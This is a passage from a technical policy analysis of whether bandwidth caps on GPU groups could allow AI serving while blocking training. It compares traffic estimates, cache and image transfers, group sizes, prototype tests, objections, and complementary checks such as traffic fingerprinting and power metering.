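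Compression could also help. Scher and Thiergart expect that it could shrink text to less than one bit per token. At one bit, the Kimi K2.5 rack would need 113 KB/s, just under the cap. But compressing text that much requires running a language model at both ends of the connection to predict each token, which would use some of the computing power meant for serving.

The agent figure includes cached text, so actual traffic depends mainly on whether each conversation stays with one group. In the agent test, the median input is 140,000 tokens, and up to 99.2% of it could come from the cache, according to SemiAnalysis. If the group keeps the earlier text so that only new text has to enter, incoming traffic could fall from about 10 MB/s to 80 KB/s, which is within the cap.

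The next table compares the gap between serving and training in 2024 with the gap now. The new training figure is Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for a 671-billion-parameter model, and the new serving figure is the Kimi K2.5 result. The low-communication figures assume a 10,000-fold saving in both cases.

| | 2024 | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 128 H100s | 72 GB200s |
| Text for serving | 85 KB/s | 1.9 MB/s |
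| Ordinary gradient exchange, each way | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
| Ratio to serving | 1.5 million | 70,000 |
| Low-communication training, each way | 13.1 MB/s | 13.4 MB/s |
| Ratio to serving | 154 | 7 |

A cap could still block ordinary training while leaving plenty of bandwidth for serving. Low-communication training is much harder to limit. A cap of 2 MB/s would leave just enough bandwidth for the Kimi K2.5 rack, but it would slow low-communication training only about sevenfold, far less than the hundredfold slowdown Scher and Thiergart wanted.

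The gap may be wider than the table suggests. The 10,000-fold saving combines two results, one of them from fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that both hold together for a large new model. Training on 16,384 GPUs would also use 228 racks, each working as a separate learner, and low-communication methods have produced worse models in tests with 128 learners.

Separate limits on incoming and outgoing traffic would widen the gap further, because training groups have to send about as much as they receive. In the Kimi K2.5 case, limiting outgoing traffic to 0.2 MB/s would slow low-communication training more than 60-fold. The slowdown would be smaller if the limit had to allow for a reasoning service with long answers. In the DeepSeek R1 test, prompts and answers were equally long, so the rack would need an outgoing limit of 1.1 MB/s, which would slow low-communication training only about 12-fold.

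Sarbakysh and Moskvin's suggested limit of 1 to 10 Mb/s also leaves no margin, because their own estimate for a 72-GPU group serving DeepSeek-R1 is 1.4 MB/s, or 11 Mb/s.

### Caches, images and new weights

Text is the smallest thing a modern serving system sends. The table shows how long larger transfers would take under the 2024 cap and under Lucid's cap if nothing else used the connection. The figures for the prompt and its caches assume a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

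| Transfer | Size | At 1 Mb/s | At 1 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt as text | 0.2 MB | 2 seconds | 2 milliseconds |
| KV cache, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89 MB | 12 minutes | 0.7 seconds |
| KV cache, DeepSeek-V3 | 7 GB | 16 hours | 56 seconds |
| Weights of Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 144 days | 3.5 hours |

Under the 2024 cap, an operator could not run prefill in one group and decoding in another, even with the small caches of the newest models. Lucid's cap would allow an occasional transfer of a small cache, but not the many transfers per second that a busy rack would need. So both phases would have to fit inside one group, and groups could not share a store of cached prompts.

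This makes the group larger than the expert group alone. In SemiAnalysis's test of DeepSeek R1 at 91 tokens per second per user, the rack used 12 GPUs for prefill and 32 for decoding, so the group would need at least 44. DeepSeek's published layout for V3 used 32 GPUs for prefill and 144 for decoding. That total of 176 exceeds the 128 GPUs that Scher and Thiergart thought would be enough for efficient serving, although newer chips with more memory could probably do the same work in a smaller group.

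Images also use much more bandwidth than text. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, generating one image every two seconds produced bursts of about 700 KB/s, more than five times the 2024 cap. Short videos caused less traffic because each one took so long to generate. Images in prompts can be a bigger problem. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack processing mostly images would receive 30 to 60 MB/s, compared with 5 to 6 MB/s for text once encryption and formatting are included. Lucid chose a cap of 1 Gb/s, or 125 MB/s, so that even the image-heavy case would use at most half of it.

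Scher and Thiergart suggest letting images into a group but allowing only text out, or setting aside some groups for images and video under closer supervision. Text-only output would work for a service that answers questions about pictures, but an image generator would need one of the supervised groups.

Weight updates for reinforcement learning can also exceed a bandwidth cap. The earlier best-case estimate for a 671-billion-parameter model, 22 MB/s, is about 180 times the 2024 cap but well below Lucid's. Under the 2024 cap, an operator would have to wait for a period of full speed to deliver new weights.

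### How large a group to allow

A capped group has to be large enough to serve the biggest permitted model, but a larger group can also do more training without sending anything outside. Based on computing power alone, 128 H100s running as efficiently as DeepSeek's chips would take almost two and a half years to repeat DeepSeek-V3's initial training. One GB200 rack would take about 20 months. A group of 576 GPUs, the size of a multi-rack system NVIDIA has announced, would take two and a half months even if its GPUs were no faster than the GB200's.

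With larger domains, the cap would not prevent training. If a whole Ironwood pod counted as one domain, its 9,216 chips could repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run in about four months, even if each chip were only as fast as an H100. A cap on the pod's outside connection would not slow the run, because no gradients would have to leave the pod.

A regulator could limit domains to a smaller size than chip makers choose. The widest expert group in the published InferenceX tests used 32 GPUs, and published TPU examples use at most 16 chips, so a limit based on the needs of one replica could be much smaller than a pod and possibly smaller than a rack. However, Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, and future models may need more.

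Setting the limit too low would make serving expensive. Groups of eight B200s could not hold Kimi K3. Going by the earlier comparison, their throughput per GPU with DeepSeek R1 would be less than half of a rack's at 100 tokens per second per user, but only about 13% lower at 25. The real gap would probably be larger, because the servers in that comparison sent caches to one another over Ethernet, which a cap would prevent.

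A fixed set is the least flexible design as serving groups grow, because the manufacturer decides its size before anyone knows how large the next models will be. An eight-GPU set of H100s would have been a reasonable choice in 2023 but could not serve today's largest open models.

Broken chips are also a bigger problem in larger fixed sets. By the earlier estimate, a 72-GPU group has all its nodes working only 63% of the time. O'Gara and colleagues list how to replace broken hardware securely as an open question, and expect this to be hardest for fixed sets.

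A regulator with an adjustable cap can raise the number of linked chips as models grow, but every increase also allows more training inside each group. Limits in network equipment have the same drawback, and their bandwidth cap must also rise over time because a larger or faster group serves more users and sends more text. Slowing the links inside a group would not help, since both serving and training need those links for tensor and expert parallelism.

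Lucid accepts that a rack can train a model small enough to fit inside it. Its design is meant to prevent only the training of models much larger than the ones the racks serve. Lucid assumes that a rack serves a model with 6 trillion parameters, its estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 6 of the rack's 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory.

Training needs about six to ten times as much memory per parameter as serving. A single training copy of a model with 60 trillion parameters would therefore fill the memory of 36 to 71 racks, and those racks would have to exchange data constantly through their slow outside connections. Lucid estimates that training this way would take at least 350 times as much GPU time as normal training, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times. At 350 times, a training run that normally needs about 440 racks for three months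 would occupy 10,000 racks for four years.

Lucid used Claude to produce this analysis, and nobody has tested the design. The penalty depends on the size of the forbidden model. A model only twice as large as the ones in service would face a much smaller penalty, and one of the same size might face none.

Lucid's cap is also almost ten times the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart wanted to block, so the cap alone would not stop low-communication training of a model the size of Llama. However, Lucid says the random router would still make combining racks inefficient.

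### Tests on real GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two servers, each with two A100s. Training averaged 2 to 3 GB/s for both a dense model and an MoE model. Text generation averaged about 10 KB/s, and image and video generation stayed below 1 MB/s. Their monitor also detected a basic attempt to train with less communication.

Loading a model exceeded the limit, as expected. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional large transfers, or having a trusted server check the weights before passing them to the group. Loading sends data in only one direction, which helps distinguish it from training.

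The results confirm that ordinary training and ordinary serving produce very different network traffic, but they don't show whether the two are converging. The models fit on one or two GPUs, and the tests didn't include wide expert groups, separate prefill servers or cache transfers, which make modern serving more like training or add traffic between groups.

The prototype is also insecure. Its monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". They argue that it could still be useful at first for companies that want to build confidence voluntarily, since installing it would take a few weeks of engineering work. An agreement between hostile governments would need equipment that both sides trust.

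It isn't clear where that equipment should go. O'Gara and colleagues note that existing management software can monitor a whole cluster but may be easy to tamper with. Chips and switches are harder to alter, but each can monitor only its immediate connections. Encrypting all traffic between chips could solve this, because chips without the right keys could not join the group. The H100 can already encrypt its connection to the server's processor, but protecting NVLink would probably require additional hardware.

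### Objections and replies

A developer could compensate for the cap by training for longer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin reply that a hundredfold slowdown is prohibitive, and it would turn a three-month run into one of 25 years. But their reply holds only if the cap is low enough. At the sevenfold slowdown in the updated calculation, the same run would take less than two years, which a determined government might accept.

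Better training methods could reduce the traffic further. O'Gara and colleagues warn that decentralised training might eventually make training feasible across groups with deliberately slow connections. Scher and Thiergart expect that the limits will have to change, but think it unlikely that gradients will ever need as little bandwidth as tokens. That view is harder to justify with a gap of seven than with a gap of 154.

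The objection about generated data is harder to answer. A developer could use capped groups to generate answers for reinforcement learning, or to write training text for another model. The output is text, which passes easily through any cap that permits serving. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if this work came to make up most of the cost of training, the limits might do little to slow training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave reinforcement learning to future research.

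A cap could still restrict the last stage, in which the developer updates the weights. For a large model, this stage requires either one large group of chips or several groups that exchange gradients, but the developer would need fewer unrestricted chips than for ordinary training.

Some of the safeguards would make serving more expensive. Lucid's random router is a particular problem for coding agents, because it would usually send each turn of a conversation to a group that doesn't hold the earlier cache. Lucid assumes at least 100 groups behind each router, so a request would reach the right one about 1% of the time. Otherwise, the new group would have to process all 140,000 tokens of a typical agent input instead of about 1,100, which is roughly 125 times as much prefill. Lucid includes the extra text in its bandwidth estimate but says the effect on performance needs more research.

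Lucid would also make each group a "pure inference appliance". A model could generate requests to search the web or run code, but a separate system outside the group would have to carry them out and return the results. According to Lucid, most developers could adapt their serving software with modest changes. Researchers who need to fine-tune models, install new software or debug programs interactively would have to do much of that work elsewhere.

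Hidden connections are another concern, since even a mobile phone link could be fast enough to help with training. Scher and Thiergart suggest shielding each group against radio signals, in addition to inspections and cameras. The physical security could cost more than the network equipment.

### Checks that could accompany a cap

A bandwidth cap limits how much data leaves a group but doesn't reveal what the data contains. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a digital fingerprint and timestamp for all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. An inspector could later require the operator to show that its declared work matched those records.

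Lucid describes this kind of check as stronger than its own when inspectors also rerun some of the work. But rerunning takes extra GPUs and a place that both sides trust to keep the weights and users' data safe. The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different runs, so a mismatch is hard to interpret. Lucid presents its capped racks as a first step that operators could deploy sooner.

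A cap on traffic leaving a group of chips can't prevent training inside the group, but power measurements could help detect it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect synchronous training hidden in a workload that the operator has declared as inference. This method doesn't depend on gradients crossing a slow link, so it could detect some of the training that larger serving groups make possible.

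Some operators may want restricted connections to protect their models from theft. A limit on outgoing data makes a model's weights harder to steal because they are so much larger than its answers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic already uses such limits. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a stricter design, with separate zones and links that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. RAND says operators could build such sites with existing technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity and fixed software make them unsuitable for many other services.
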